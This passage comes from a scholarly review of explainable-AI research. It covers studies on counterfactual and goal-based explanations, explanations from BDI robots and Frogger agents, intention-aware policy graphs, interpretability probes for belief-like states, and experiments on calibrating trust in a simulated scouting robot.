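Earlier research had found that people like counterfactual explanations. In *How people reason with counterfactual and causal explanations for Artificial Intelligence decisions*, Celar and Byrne (2023) tested 177 people with two imaginary apps. One judged whether a person was over the alcohol limit for driving, based on details such as weight, units of alcohol and whether the person had eaten. The other judged whether a chemical was safe to handle, using technical measures most people would not recognise.

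Each participant saw one app make 16 decisions. Some read counterfactual explanations, for example that Zoe would have been over the limit if she had drunk more units. Others read causal ones, for example that she was under the limit because she had drunk few units. On average, people rated the counterfactual explanations as more helpful, for both alcohol and chemicals.

Gyevnar and colleagues suggest that people see a self-driving car as an agent and want to know its purposes, while an alcohol calculator is too simple to be seen that way. This may be right, but the counterfactuals in the two studies were also very different. Celar and Byrne gave their two groups the same information in different forms, and both forms explained why the app had reached its decision. Gyevnar and colleagues asked writers to imagine changes to a scene and told them that the car's new actions need not be the best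 ones. They then asked raters whether these counterfactuals explained the car's actual behaviour. One writer answered that the car could have kept going and perhaps hit the pedestrians. Raters gave this answer a low score for quality (2.13), as one would expect, since it doesn't explain why the car stopped.

A fairer test would compare sentences with matching content, such as "It stopped because people were crossing", "It would not have stopped if nobody had been crossing" and "It stopped to let people cross". If people still chose the last, they would be preferring explanations that give a purpose, not just explanations that answer the right question.

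Celar and Byrne also asked participants to predict what the app would decide in 16 new cases. Those who had read counterfactual explanations did no better than the others, although people had found these explanations more helpful. Overall, participants got 66 per cent of the alcohol cases and 56 per cent of the chemical ones right, compared with 50 per cent expected from guessing. Celar and Byrne report that Warren and colleagues had earlier found the same pattern, with counterfactuals making people more satisfied and trusting but no better at predicting.

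In a second experiment, 173 other people decided what they would do themselves, such as whether they would drive. The preference for counterfactuals was weaker than in the first experiment and not statistically significant, but the decisions of people who had read them matched the app's more often. Counterfactuals led to better decisions in eight of the 16 cases and worse ones in six. A designer could not have worked out from the ratings alone, in either experiment, which explanations helped people more.

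### What a kitchen robot should mention

Designers also have to choose which of a robot's many beliefs and goals to mention. Wang, Calandra and Klös (2025), in *Effective Explanations for Belief-Desire-Intention Robots*, asked 33 people at universities about a household robot. They saw a picture of a kitchen and read descriptions of the robot doing something unexpected. In one, a user wants the dirty cups on the table put in the dishwasher. The robot goes to the dishwasher first and opens it, although the table is nearer.

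The participants said how surprised they were and whether they wanted an explanation. They then rated how useful six explanations were, from 1 to 5.

| What the explanation contained | Average usefulness |
|---|---|
| The key circumstances behind the action | 4.38 |
| The key circumstances and an unnecessary further action | 4.06 |
| A long account of the robot's current beliefs | 3.88 |
| A long account of its current intentions | 3.34 |
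| Only its overall goal | 1.59 |
| Only the action itself | 1.53 |

People may rate an explanation highly when it gives them a fact they are missing, whether this is a goal or a belief. This could explain why the overall goal scored low in the kitchen, while mentioning goals went with higher ratings in the study of the blue car. In the kitchen, the user had set the goal herself, so the robot would tell her nothing new by saying it was loading the dishwasher. She needed to know that the dishwasher was closed and that the robot couldn't open it with its hands full. The people who rated explanations of the blue car, unlike those who wrote them, had not been told where it was going.

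This would also fit Malle's observation that onlookers can guess a person's desires more easily than her beliefs, because the circumstances people wanted to hear about are beliefs in the robot's program. However, a robot can say "the dishwasher is closed" without mentioning its beliefs, and an engineer could hear this as a mechanistic explanation. The ratings are therefore evidence about what a robot should mention, but not about whether it should say "I think".

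The study was small, and 70 per cent of participants were between 25 and 34. Wang and colleagues compare the average ratings without testing whether the differences are statistically significant. The gap of almost three points between the key circumstances and the overall goal is too large to dismiss, but the gap between the two best explanations may be due to chance.

People wanted an explanation mainly when the robot had surprised them. Each additional point on a five-point scale of surprise multiplied the odds of wanting one by 3.3 (95 per cent confidence interval 1.9 to 5.6). The 120 answers analysed came from only 33 people, and each person's answers were probably similar to one another, so the true uncertainty may be greater.

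Wang and colleagues used these results to design two procedures for BDI agents. The first determines when the robot explains an action. For each action, the robot keeps a list of the actions the user expects next. If its next action is not on the list, the robot explains that action and adds it to the list. For example, it explains only once why it opens the dishwasher before fetching the cups.

The second procedure selects what the robot mentions. A BDI robot's intentions form a hierarchy, in which opening the dishwasher is part of putting away a cup. The robot looks up the conditions that led it to adopt its current intention and the larger intentions it is part of. It then finds the next step in its plan that will change one of those conditions. Here, the robot would report that the dishwasher is closed and that it is going there to open it.

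The researchers built both procedures into a simulated household robot but did not ask people to rate its explanations. Winikoff and colleagues, who explain the behavior of BDI agents partly in terms of the agents' values, have evaluated their method with users.

### Goals and beliefs at a diabetes camp

Kaptein, Broekens and colleagues (2017), in *Personalised Self-Explanation by Robots*, compared explanations based on goals with explanations based on beliefs. They programmed Nao, a small humanoid robot, as a BDI agent that helps children manage type 1 diabetes. At a camp in the Netherlands, 19 children aged 8 to 11 and 19 parents heard the robot describe nine of its actions. It explained each action once by a goal and once by a belief, and the participants chose the explanation that better helped them understand the action.

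In one example, the robot told a boy named Jimmy to take dextrose, a sugar, because his blood sugar was low. The belief-based explanation was that Jimmy did not yet know how to correct his blood sugar, and the goal-based one was that the robot wanted to teach him how to cope. The typical child chose the goal-based explanation for six of the nine actions, and the typical parent for seven. Both groups chose goals more often than expected by chance, but the difference between the groups was only just significant (p = 0.042).

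Kaptein and colleagues suggest that adults particularly want to know the purpose of what someone is teaching them, and that children may be keener to see things from the robot's point of view, which an explanation by belief requires. They did not test either idea. The wording may also have influenced the choice. In the example, the robot said "I want" when it gave its goal, but it stated the belief as a fact about Jimmy, without saying "I think". Some people may have chosen the goal explanation because the robot talked about itself in it.

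Earlier studies had given mixed results. When a program explained its actions in fighting a fire, laypeople preferred explanations that cited beliefs, while firefighting experts preferred ones that cited goals. People who already knew how to cook also preferred goals when the program explained a recipe. The families at the camp knew a lot about diabetes, so their preference for goals fits this pattern. People who know the subject can probably work out for themselves the circumstances that a layperson has to be told.

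Like the kitchen study, the camp experiment offered no explanation in terms of the robot's sensors or program. Participants had to choose between a belief and a goal, so we can't tell from their answers whether they would have preferred a mechanistic explanation to either.

### Reasons learned from Frogger players

The robots in Wang's and Kaptein's studies were BDI agents, so their programs contained the beliefs and goals that their explanations mentioned. Another group of researchers tried to produce explanations that people would find natural, without requiring them to match the program. *Rationalization* (2017) proposed explaining a machine's behaviour "as if a human had performed the behavior". The researchers tried this with *Frogger*, an arcade game in which a frog has to cross a busy road and a river. According to *Human-centered Explainable AI* (2020), they first trained their system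 on players' comments and artificial sentences modelled on them. They tested it with 53 people, who watched three agents explain their moves in different styles.

Ehsan, Tambwekar and colleagues (2019), in *Automated Rationale Generation*, then used only real comments. Sixty people played a version of the game that paused for ten seconds after every move while they said aloud why they had made it. Software transcribed their explanations, and they could correct the text. The researchers used more than 2,000 moves, each paired with the player's reason, to train a neural network of a kind common in machine translation. The network learned to turn a description of the board and the latest move into a sentence.

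The system had two versions. One received only the seven-by-seven block of squares around the frog and usually gave short reasons, such as that the path ahead was clear, so it was safe to move forward. The other received the whole board and gave longer reasons, such as that a log was not going to arrive in time.

In a first study, 128 people rated reasons from one version or the other, scoring them higher than comments picked at random from the players' recordings but lower than the best comments by real players. In a second study, 65 people compared the two versions. Forty-eight had more confidence in the agent that gave the longer reasons, and 15 in the other. Similar majorities said they would want the longer reasons from a companion robot that had made a mistake (46 to 17) or done something unexpected (45 to 18). Participants said the agent that gave longer reasons seemed to plan ahead.

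But human players made the moves in these studies, and the network generated a reason for each one afterwards. Participants were therefore more confident in one agent because of how its reasons were written.

The longer reasons could also have been unfaithful if a machine had been playing. Ehsan and colleagues had found that a learning program could play *Frogger* well when it saw only the squares around the frog. The version that people preferred could have attributed such a program's move to a log that the program could not see. Giving the network more information than the player needed made its reasons more convincing but less likely to be true of the player.

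Ehsan and colleagues acknowledge that their explanations need not reveal how the agent really decided, and that they gave up some accuracy to produce explanations quickly and in words non-experts can follow. Páez's complaint about "lying robots" applies to such explanations. Ehsan and colleagues suggest adding other kinds of explanation where people need something more technical. This would help only if users knew when to ask for them, and users who have already been given a convincing reason have little cause to ask.

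Ehsan later wrote with Mark Riedl, another of the *Frogger* researchers, about "explainability pitfalls", in which designers unintentionally mislead users. Gyevnar and colleagues cite this work when they warn about the kind of explanation they themselves prefer. If a car's maker says after an accident that the car "wanted to avoid the pedestrian", people may think of the car as more human than it is. A maker could also use such wording deliberately to distract from its own responsibility.

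### What a high rating leaves open

Even if people prefer explanations that give a purpose, they may not want ones that mention a mind. Gyevnar and colleagues count functions as purposes, for example that traffic laws exist to prevent accidents. Their questionnaire also grouped goals, desires and intentions in a single question, and did not ask about beliefs. Someone who rates "it stopped to let people cross" highly may be thinking of what the engineers designed the car to do.

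A mistake by the car would help separate a preference for talk of beliefs from a preference for the information an explanation gives. If the car braked hard for a plastic bag, it could say "I thought the bag was a child" or "my camera system classified the bag as a child". Both give the user the same information, so a consistent preference for the first would be a preference for talk of beliefs.

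People's ratings of trust can also differ from what they do. Gyevnar and colleagues asked people whether an explanation let them judge when to trust the car, but nobody had to decide whether to take the wheel. Researchers therefore also need to measure whether people act in reliance on the machine. Kaptein's dissertation *Explaining Robot Behaviour*, which includes the study at the diabetes camp, reports that children may follow a robot's suggestions more often when it gives no explanation. Adding explanations, even ones that children liked, could therefore make a robot less effective at getting them to follow good advice.

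People can also find a false explanation helpful. In two further experiments, with 184 and 186 participants, Celar and Byrne reversed all of the apps' decisions and explained the wrong results. For example, the alcohol app might report that someone was under the limit because he had drunk on an empty stomach. People rated these explanations as less helpful than equally wrong ones about chemicals they had no knowledge of, presumably because they knew enough about alcohol to notice that something was wrong. Patients and loan applicants often can't check a machine's explanation of a decision about them either, so a high rating from them would be poor evidence that the explanation was true.

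## Building agents that can truthfully report beliefs and goals

People sometimes rate false explanations highly, so designers also need a way to tell whether a machine's stated reasons are true. The delivery robot can truthfully say it thought the door was locked only if something inside it represented the door as locked and affected its route. Engineers can arrange this fairly easily if they write the robot's beliefs and goals into its program. If the robot learned its behaviour from experience, it may have no list of goals to consult, so researchers have to infer its goals from what it does or search its neural network for something that works like a belief.

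### Agents with stored goals

A BDI agent stores beliefs, goals and a library of plans for reaching those goals. Each plan specifies what triggers it, when the agent can use it and what steps it contains. *Why Bad Coffee?* (Winikoff, Sidorenko and colleagues, 2022) represents such plans as a tree, with the agent's main goal at the top, subgoals on the branches and actions at the ends.

A goal can divide into subgoals in three ways. The agent may have to achieve them all in a fixed order, achieve them all in any order, or choose one of several options. It can choose an option only if it believes that option's condition holds. For example, to deliver a parcel, a robot has to collect it, get to room 12 and unload it, in that order. It can get to room 12 through the door, if it believes the door is unlocked, or along the corridor, if it believes the corridor is clear. Each action also has preconditions,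 which must hold before the agent can act, and postconditions, which hold afterwards.

When several options are open, an agent's beliefs and goals don't determine which one it takes. Winikoff and colleagues therefore add valuings, the third kind of reason in Malle's scheme, and represent them as preferences between options. In their example, an academic named Jo is visiting another university, wants coffee, and has three ways to get it.

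| Source | Condition | Quality | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kitchen machine | A staff card is available | Bad | Free |
| Ann's office | Ann is in | Good | Free |
| Coffee shop | Jo has money | Very good | High |

Jo most wants better coffee than the kitchen machine makes. After that, he wants to save money, and then to avoid a long walk.

Suppose that a staff card is available and Jo has money, but Ann is out. Jo goes to the shop, and someone asks why he paid there. The method builds its answer from the tree and a record of what Jo did:

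1. It checks that Jo did pay. If he didn't, the question makes no sense and the method returns no explanation.
2. It looks up what had to be true for him to pay, which is that he had money. It skips any branch of the tree where nothing happened before the payment.
3. It explains his choice between the three sources. He could go to the shop because he had money, he couldn't use Ann's machine because she was out, and he preferred the shop's coffee to the kitchen's.
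4. It looks for later actions that depended on this one. Jo had to pay in order to get his coffee.
5. It adds the goals that the action served. It mentions getting coffee from the shop, but leaves out getting coffee, because the first implies the second.
6. It adds any option that Jo tried without success. If he had gone to Ann's office first and found that she had left for a meeting, the answer would include this.

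A second procedure turns the result into English. The wording is still stiff, as in "I needed to pay shop in order to getCoffee shop".

These reasons can be faithful because they come from the same tree the agent follows. If we made an agent with Jo's preferences believe that Ann was in, it would go to her office instead, because her coffee is real and free. So a BDI agent can match folk psychology in wording and mechanism, at least for the choices in its tree.

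But the method assumes that the agent chose by preference. Whenever the agent had another option, the explanation includes a statement that it preferred the one it took. If a program takes the first available plan on its list, "I preferred the shop" would be false. The English version also presents the agent's beliefs as facts, which would mislead a listener if the agent had misread Ann's calendar.

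The tree also doesn't explain where the beliefs came from. A delivery robot could plan with a BDI program but use a neural network to recognise doors. It could truthfully report that it took the corridor because it believed the door was locked, but not why it believed this. Its behaviour might also fail to match a person's if, as Bridewell complains, its beliefs and intentions do much less than a person's do.

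### Which reasons people wanted from a BDI agent

Winikoff and colleagues tested their explanations in two surveys. In the first, 109 people recruited online read about the coffee example. Each was told about one of three choices and ranked five explanations of it:

- a preference and the relevant beliefs ("This is the best possible coffee available; I had no money")
- a general preference ("This is the best possible coffee available")
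- a specific preference ("This coffee is better than the kitchen and cheaper than in the shop")
- the relevant beliefs alone
- the goal and the belief that made the choice possible ("I wanted coffee; Ann was in her room")

People ranked the first and third above the others. Two of the three groups also ranked the first above the third, so a preference alone was not always enough. The general preference came last except among people who read that the agent had gone to the shop, where the coffee really was the best.

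The last explanation on the list combines just a desire and a belief, which philosophers often use as their example of folk psychology. It may have done badly because everyone already knew that the agent wanted coffee, and Ann being in didn't explain why it chose her coffee over the shop's. The specific preference explains that choice. This fits the kitchen robot results, where people gave low ratings to explanations that stated only a goal they already knew.

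In the second survey, about a software personal assistant, people preferred explanations that included preferences, beliefs and goals. Including a preference had the strongest association with a high ranking. People did not prefer explanations that mentioned which later action a step made possible. As in several earlier studies, both surveys offered only folk-psychological explanations, and neither tested whether these explanations helped people predict what the agent would do.

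### Inferring intentions from behaviour

Many machines have no goal tree. In reinforcement learning, for example, a program learns by trial and error which actions earn reward. The result is a policy, a rule for what to do in each situation, and it need not contain any record of a goal. Sometimes outsiders can't inspect the policy because it is too complex or a company keeps it private.

*Why Interpreting Intent Is Key for Trustworthiness* (2024) argues for explaining such agents by their intentions. It accepts that AI systems don't have beliefs, desires or intentions because they aren't conscious, but holds that attributing these states to them helps people understand the systems. It also describes inferring intentions from observation alone as an unsolved problem.

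Later that year, most of the same researchers proposed a method in *Intention-aware policy graphs* (Gimenez-Abalos, Alvarez-Napagao and colleagues, 2024). They begin by recording what an agent does. They describe each situation with a few simple features, such as where the agent is and what it is holding, and treat situations with the same features as one state. They then count how often the agent takes each action in each state and which state comes next. The result is a policy graph, a network of states linked by probabilities.

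A person then proposes a desire that the agent might have. Formally, a desire is a pair, consisting of a set of states and an action that would fulfil the desire in those states. For the delivery robot, it could be the state "at room 12 with the parcel" and the action "unload". The agent's intention to fulfil the desire, starting from a state s, is the probability that it will reach one of those states and perform the action:

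I(s) = Σ P(p) × P(a | e)

The sum covers every path p from s to a state e where the agent could fulfil the desire. P(p) is the probability that the agent follows the path, and P(a | e) is the probability that it performs the required action a when it gets there. The sum excludes paths on which the agent has already fulfilled the desire, because otherwise the total could exceed 1.

The researchers attribute the intention to the agent only if I(s) is at least C, which they call the commitment threshold. C can be any value above 0 and up to 1, and they set it at 0.5 in their experiments. Montese's *Explaining Agent Intentions* (2026) defines intention the same way.

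Suppose we have watched the delivery robot for a month and found that it is carrying the parcel in every state in the table.

| State | What the robot does next | Intention to deliver |
|---|---|---|
| At room 12 | Unloads (95%) or leaves for the charger (5%) | 0.95 |
| In the corridor | Reaches room 12 (90%) or ends up at the charger (10%) | 0.9 × 0.95 = 0.855 |
| At the closed door | Waits (50%), takes the corridor (40%) or goes to the charger (10%) | 0.684 |
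| At the charger | Never delivers the parcel | 0 |

Calculating the value at the closed door takes an extra step because the robot can wait there any number of times. The chance that it takes the corridor at once and then delivers is 0.4 × 0.855, or 0.342. Each wait before taking the corridor halves that chance, and the chances for all possible numbers of waits add up to 0.684.

We would say that the robot at the closed door intends to deliver the parcel if the threshold is 0.5, but not if it is 0.7, even though its behaviour is the same in both cases. A higher threshold makes each attribution more reliable but leaves more of the behaviour unexplained.

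The graph can also be used to explain why the robot took the corridor. Taking it raised the probability of delivery from 0.684 to 0.855, so the method reports that the robot took the corridor in order to deliver the parcel.

### Intentions in a kitchen and on the road

Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues tested the method on *Overcooked*, a video game in which two cooks make and serve onion soup. They proposed three desires: to put the first onion in a pot, to add another and to serve the soup. In one kitchen layout, they could attribute an intention to one of the learned agents 77 per cent of the time, and expected it to fulfil the intention in 91 per cent of those cases. In another layout, agents that specialised in serving soup spent most of the game apparently idle, and the researchers could attribute intentions to them only about 15 per cent of the time.

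Montese, Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues (2025) applied the method to 830 recorded drives of about 20 seconds each in *Explaining Autonomous Vehicles with Intention-aware Policy Graphs*. Their list of desires included keeping to a lane, stopping for pedestrians and ignoring stop signs. Again with a threshold of 0.5, they could attribute at least one intention to the car 75.7 per cent of the time, with a 92.0 per cent chance that the car would fulfil it. But lane keeping was the only common intention. They attributed an intention to let pedestrians use a crossing only 1.0 per cent of the time, and the car was less likely to fulfil it, at 83.6 per cent.

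The graph's explanations depend on which desires the researchers list. In one drive, another car cut in without signalling, and the recorded car braked. The list did not include avoiding a collision. When the researchers queried the graph about why the car would brake, the best explanation was that braking had a 20 per cent chance of slightly raising the car's intention to change to the left lane (by 0.008). The researchers did not think this was the real reason, and suggested that the car braked to fulfil a desire missing from their list, such as avoiding obstacles.

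Montese later uses the same scene to illustrate a better answer, that the car stopped because it had a high intention to avoid collisions. To get that answer from the graph, someone would first have to add avoiding collisions to the list. The person who writes the list supplies the possible motives, and the data show how well the behaviour fits each one.

### A summary of behaviour

An intention of this kind summarizes what the agent tends to do but does not cause it. The researchers calculate it from their own records, and if they deleted the policy graph, the car would drive exactly as before. In the same drive, the car began moving into the left lane soon after joining the road, but the graph showed the intention to do so only later. The researchers traced the delay to a stretch of lane divider that was missing from the map. Correcting the map would change the intention they attribute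 to the car but would not change the car itself.

A program that acts at random can also seem to have intentions. In the kitchen game, the researchers included an agent that chose every move at random. The method attributed an intention to it less than 0.1 per cent of the time, when it reached states from which its random moves would probably fulfil one of the desires. A high value shows that an outcome is likely, which may be because the agent is pursuing it or because the surroundings make it hard to avoid.

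Montese acknowledges that the definition mixes what the agent chooses with what its surroundings allow. To separate them, she proposes a second measure, potential intention, which is the highest value the agent could reach if it chose every action to fulfil that desire. Suppose the delivery robot fails in the corridor only because people block its way. If it always took the corridor at once and unloaded at room 12, it would deliver the parcel 90 per cent of the time. Its potential intention at the closed door is therefore 0.9, compared with an actual value of 0.684, and the difference comes from its own choices.

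This helps, but it doesn't deal with false beliefs. Suppose the robot can't detect glass and keeps driving at a closed glass door. A person watching would say it is trying to get through because it thinks the way is clear. But the robot never gets through, so its intention and potential intention to do so are both 0. People can intend something impossible if they don't know it is impossible. The graph contains only what the observers saw happen, with no separate record of what the robot takes to be true.

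The method can produce the right wording, and its success rates measure how often the agent does what the attributed intention would lead people to expect. They don't establish that the intention matches the mechanism behind the behaviour. For some purposes, this may not matter. Montese and colleagues attributed an intention to ignore a stop sign 3.2 per cent of the time, with a 90.2 per cent chance of fulfilment, and a regulator could use this to decide which drives to investigate. But to fix the problem, engineers would need to know whether the car failed to see the signs or saw them and drove on. Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues accept that questions about what an agent would have done in other circumstances require a causal model, which the graph doesn't provide.

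### Looking for beliefs inside a neural network

Researchers have to look inside the machine to find a cause. In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the philosopher David Chalmers says they would need to find the machine's attitudes to propositions. A proposition is something that can be true or false, such as that the door is locked. Beliefs, desires and suppositions are different attitudes to a proposition.

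Finding the concepts "door" and "locked" in a network is not enough to identify a belief or goal, because both would be active whether the network represented the door as locked or as not locked. Finding the whole proposition isn't enough either, because a delivery robot might believe that the door is locked while a security robot might want it to be locked, and the two would behave very differently.

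Chalmers's long-term aim is "thought logging", a system that would list a machine's most important beliefs, goals and other attitudes as they change. He also suggests reason logging, which would record when one attitude contributed substantially to producing another. A faithful reason explanation needs something like this second record, because the robot may have a thousand beliefs when it turns into the corridor, and a list of them would not show which ones made it turn.

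To help decide what a pattern of activity in a network represents, researchers can test what information it carries and how the network uses it. For example, a pattern that appears when doors are locked and not otherwise carries information about whether they are locked. If researchers switch the pattern from "locked" to "unlocked" and a robot controlled by the network then heads for the door, the pattern affects the robot's choice as a belief about the door should.

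Researchers have done something similar with a network trained to play the board game Othello. They trained a probe, a small separate program, to work out from the network's activity which squares held black or white pieces. They then altered the activity so that a black piece on one square registered as white, and the network made moves that suited the altered board. Chalmers considers this stronger evidence than the probe's accuracy alone.

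In another experiment, researchers found the part of a language model that was important for answering that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris. After they edited it, the model answered "Rome" and advised people who wanted to see the tower to fly there. But when prompted with "Rome has a tower called", it did not complete the sentence with "the Eiffel Tower". A person who believed the tower was in Rome could also name it when asked about a tower in Rome, so the edited state functioned only partly like a belief.

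### What should count as a belief

Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, propose requirements that a language model's internal state must meet to count as belief-like. They explain why researchers can't use some of the usual tests for belief on a model. For example, we can find out which of two events a person thinks is more likely by offering her a dollar if she picks the one that happens, but a language model can't receive the dollar and may have no interest in money. However, researchers can read and alter every number inside the model, which they can't do with a brain.

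Their four requirements are accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use. Applied to the delivery robot, they would mean roughly that

- its state for "the door is locked" is usually right,
- it doesn't represent the same door as both locked and unlocked,
- it represents this in the same way for different kinds of door, and
- it relies on this state in choosing its route.

The better a state meets these requirements, the more useful it is to call it a belief. Herrmann and Levinstein accept that language models may have no such states. If so, they think it would probably not be very useful to say that the models have beliefs.

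The requirements guard against the common mistake of assuming that a probe detects truth because it separates true sentences from false ones. The probe may be detecting some other difference between them. Similarly, a probe for locked doors might be detecting darkness if most of the locked doors in its training examples were in unlit corridors.

Probes also find only what researchers look for, so a mistaken belief that nobody has thought of would go unnoticed. To train a probe, researchers usually need to choose a proposition in advance and know in which cases it is true. This is easy for a board game but hard for much of what a machine might believe about the world.

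Sparse auto-encoders can reveal things that researchers didn't think to look for. A sparse auto-encoder is a separate network that learns to describe a model's internal activity as a combination of a few features from a very long list. Researchers at the AI company Anthropic used one with 34 million features on their language model Claude 3 Sonnet. One feature responded to the Golden Gate Bridge, and when they strengthened it, the model talked about the bridge obsessively. But Chalmers points out that this method is better at finding concepts than whole propositions. For example, a log containing "door", "locked" and "corridor" would not give an agent's reason for what it did.

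### Concepts that a model is ready to put into words

More recently, Gurnee, Sofroniew, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic argued in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (July 2026) that some of a model's internal representations are available for report, deliberate reasoning and flexible use, while most of its processing is not. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) introduces the idea by contrasting a plan that someone can describe with the unnoticed brain activity that controls her posture.

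MindBlog's *Do Language Models Have a Global Workspace?* (2026) describes the Jacobian lens, a tool that identifies concepts a model is "poised to verbalize" by measuring how a pattern of activity affects the model's later output, averaged over many contexts. In their commentary on the work, *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, Dehaene and Naccache (2026) note that the reportable representations lie in a band of layers in the middle of the network.

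The tool is relevant to faithful explanation because it looks for states that affect what the model later says. If the states that a model can put into words are also the ones it reasons with, its reports are more likely to be true. But a model can be ready to say "locked" without believing that the door is locked, since it might be about to say that the door is not locked, or to ask whether it is. An average over many contexts also doesn't show what the concept did on a particular occasion, which someone asking about the robot's detour wants to know.

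Goals are harder to find than beliefs. In his review of the methods available in early 2025, Chalmers notes that probes work for belief-like states but that it isn't obvious how to extend them to goals. Researchers can train a probe for "the door is locked" by checking the door, but to train one for "I want to get to room 12", they would need some independent way of knowing what the robot wanted. They could look at its behaviour, but that may fit several goals.

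A neural network can easily achieve a match in wording, because a language model can produce sentences about beliefs and desires whether or not they are faithful. The Eiffel Tower experiment shows that a match in behaviour has to be tested. The best evidence so far for a match in mechanism concerns narrow, belief-like states, such as the position of a piece on a board.

Even a complete account of a network's states might not use familiar terms. Chalmers thinks AI systems will have something like goals and models of the world, but he expects that researchers may need to replace "belief" and "desire" with more precise categories. He is also mainly concerned with explanations for scientists. If a robot's internal states are only partly like beliefs, its designers may have to choose between a familiar but somewhat inaccurate explanation and an accurate one that users have to learn to understand.

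## Experiments on trust calibration

A designer choosing between a familiar explanation and an accurate one needs to know how each affects the way people use the machine. Research on trust calibration examines how people respond to a machine's correct and incorrect advice.

### Measuring calibrated reliance

Suppose three people each make 100 decisions between two options, with advice from a machine that is right 80 times. Ada follows all of it and makes 80 correct decisions. Ben follows 76 of the 80 right answers and 6 of the 20 wrong ones. Rejecting the other 14 wrong answers means choosing the right option, so he gets 76 + 14 = 90 correct. Cora also follows the advice 82 times, but she picks those cases at random and gets about 69 correct.

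| | Right advice followed | Wrong advice followed | Advice followed in all | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ada | 80 of 80 | 20 of 20 | 100 | 80 |
| Ben | 76 of 80 | 6 of 20 | 82 | 90 |
| Cora | about 66 of 80 | about 16 of 20 | 82 | about 69 |

All three might accurately rate the machine's trustworthiness at 80 out of 100, so a questionnaire would show no difference between them. Compliance, the share of advice a person follows, would not distinguish Ben from Cora either. To find out that only Ben can tell good advice from bad, a researcher has to count separately how often people follow wrong advice (overreliance) and how often they reject right advice (underreliance).

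These counts can still be misleading. If Ben would have made 90 correct decisions without advice, the machine hasn't helped him. Some mistakes are also more serious than others. When the advice is about whether a building is safe to enter, following wrong advice may be fatal, while rejecting correct advice may only waste a minute. Someone who takes extra precautions might therefore make fewer correct decisions than Ben and still be behaving sensibly.

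### A scout with a faulty camera

Wang, Pynadath and Hill (2016), in *The Impact of POMDP-Generated Explanations on Trust and Performance in Human-Robot Teams*, tested how explanations affect trust and decisions. (This is not the Wang who studied the kitchen robot.) They recruited 220 people online and analysed the results of 202. Each person went on three missions with a simulated robot, searching eight buildings in a town each time. The robot entered each building first and declared it safe or dangerous, then the person decided whether to put on protective gear. Anyone who entered a dangerous building without the gear died, and the team had to start the town again. But putting the gear on took about 30 seconds, as did taking it off.

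The robot used a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), a method for making decisions without knowing everything about the situation. It stored a probability for each possible state of the building, such as "gunmen inside", and updated these probabilities from its sensor readings. It then chose the recommendation with the best expected result, weighing its teammate's health against the time lost. For example, it could calculate the risk of entering without gear as

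P(injury) = Σ b(s) × P(injury | s, no gear)

where b(s) is the probability it gave to state s. Templates turned such numbers into English, so the robot's explanations came from the same quantities as its decisions.

Half of the robots were always right. The others had a faulty camera that missed gunmen, so they sometimes declared a dangerous building safe, though they never made the opposite mistake. The robots also differed in how they explained their recommendations:

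- One group of robots gave only the recommendation, such as "I think the place is safe."
- Another also reported what two sensors had found, a chemical and weapons detector and the camera.
- A third reported on those two sensors and a microphone, which could pick up friendly or suspicious conversations.
- The last added a level of confidence, such as "I am 78% confident about this assessment."

Wang, Pynadath and Hill (2016), in *Trust Calibration within a Human-Robot Team*, report what is almost certainly the same experiment without the two-sensor groups, since most of the figures are identical. The two papers together give these averages:

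| Robot | Explanation | Reported trust (1 to 7) | Advice followed | Correct decisions | Successful missions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty | None | 4.31 | 74.2% | 71.9% | 52.2% |
| Faulty | Two sensors | 4.28 | 77.0% | 74.0% | 43.0% |
| Faulty | Three sensors | 6.07 | 81.5% | 87.0% | 93.7% |
| Faulty | Confidence | 6.15 | 84.6% | 91.9% | 97.0% |
| Always right | None | 6.39 | 93.4% | 93.4% | 77.4% |
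| Always right | Three sensors | 6.57 | 93.0% | 93.0% | 91.7% |
| Always right | Confidence | 6.18 | 87.8% | 87.8% | 94.7% |

The three-sensor and confidence explanations significantly improved trust, correct decisions and mission success when the robot was faulty. The two-sensor explanation improved none of them. None of the explanations made a significant difference when the robot was always right, and people still ignored some of its advice.

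The faulty robot was wrong about one building in six, so someone who always obeyed it would have made about 83 per cent of her decisions correctly. People who heard no explanation did worse than this, at 71.9 per cent, while those who heard how confident the robot was did better than 83 per cent.

We can estimate from these averages how well people told good advice from bad. In 100 decisions with the confidence explanation, about 83 recommendations were right and 17 wrong. People followed 84.6 recommendations and made 91.9 correct decisions, so they must have followed about 80 of the right recommendations (96 per cent) and 5 of the wrong ones (28 per cent). These rates are very close to Ben's results. The same calculation shows that people followed 91 per cent of the right advice and 34 per cent of the wrong advice with the three-sensor explanation, 81 and 59 per cent with two sensors, and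 78 and 57 per cent with no explanation.

Even people who heard no explanation did a little better than chance at rejecting wrong advice. They could have learned that the robot was always right when it said "dangerous" and sometimes wrong when it said "safe", and so worn the gear more often when it said "safe". But they could not tell which "safe" reports to doubt.

Some of the improvement may come from how Wang and colleagues ran the experiment. They tested the no-explanation and two-sensor groups first and added the other two kinds of explanation after looking at the early results, so the groups took part at different times. They also excluded 18 people who skipped questions or left early, all of whom had been hearing explanations. Of about 50 people assigned to the faulty robot with one of the two useful explanations, 37 remained in the analysis. If those who left were mostly people who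 kept dying and having to start again, the results would make the group look more successful than it was. This probably can't account for the whole rise in successful missions from 52 to 97 per cent, but it could have exaggerated it.

### Whether "I think the place is safe" made a difference

The robot said "I think" in every group, including the one with no explanation, so these words can't account for the differences between groups. The two-sensor robot said "I think" most often. It also said it thought going in without the gear would be dangerous, a sentence the researchers later removed as redundant. Yet people did no better with the two-sensor robot than with the robot that explained nothing.

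The program produced "I think the place is safe" from the recommendation it had chosen, which depended on how much it valued time as well as on what it took to be true, so the sentence isn't strictly a report of a belief either. A robot that put enough value on time could say this about a building it thought had a 40 per cent chance of being dangerous. The confidence figure did come from the stored probability that the building was safe, so in this case the sentence that sounds least like everyday talk reported the robot's belief more faithfully.

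The sensor reports are as hard to classify as the kitchen robot's "the dishwasher is closed". A listener could hear "My microphone picked up a friendly conversation" as the robot's reason or as an instrument reading, and the experiment doesn't favour either interpretation.

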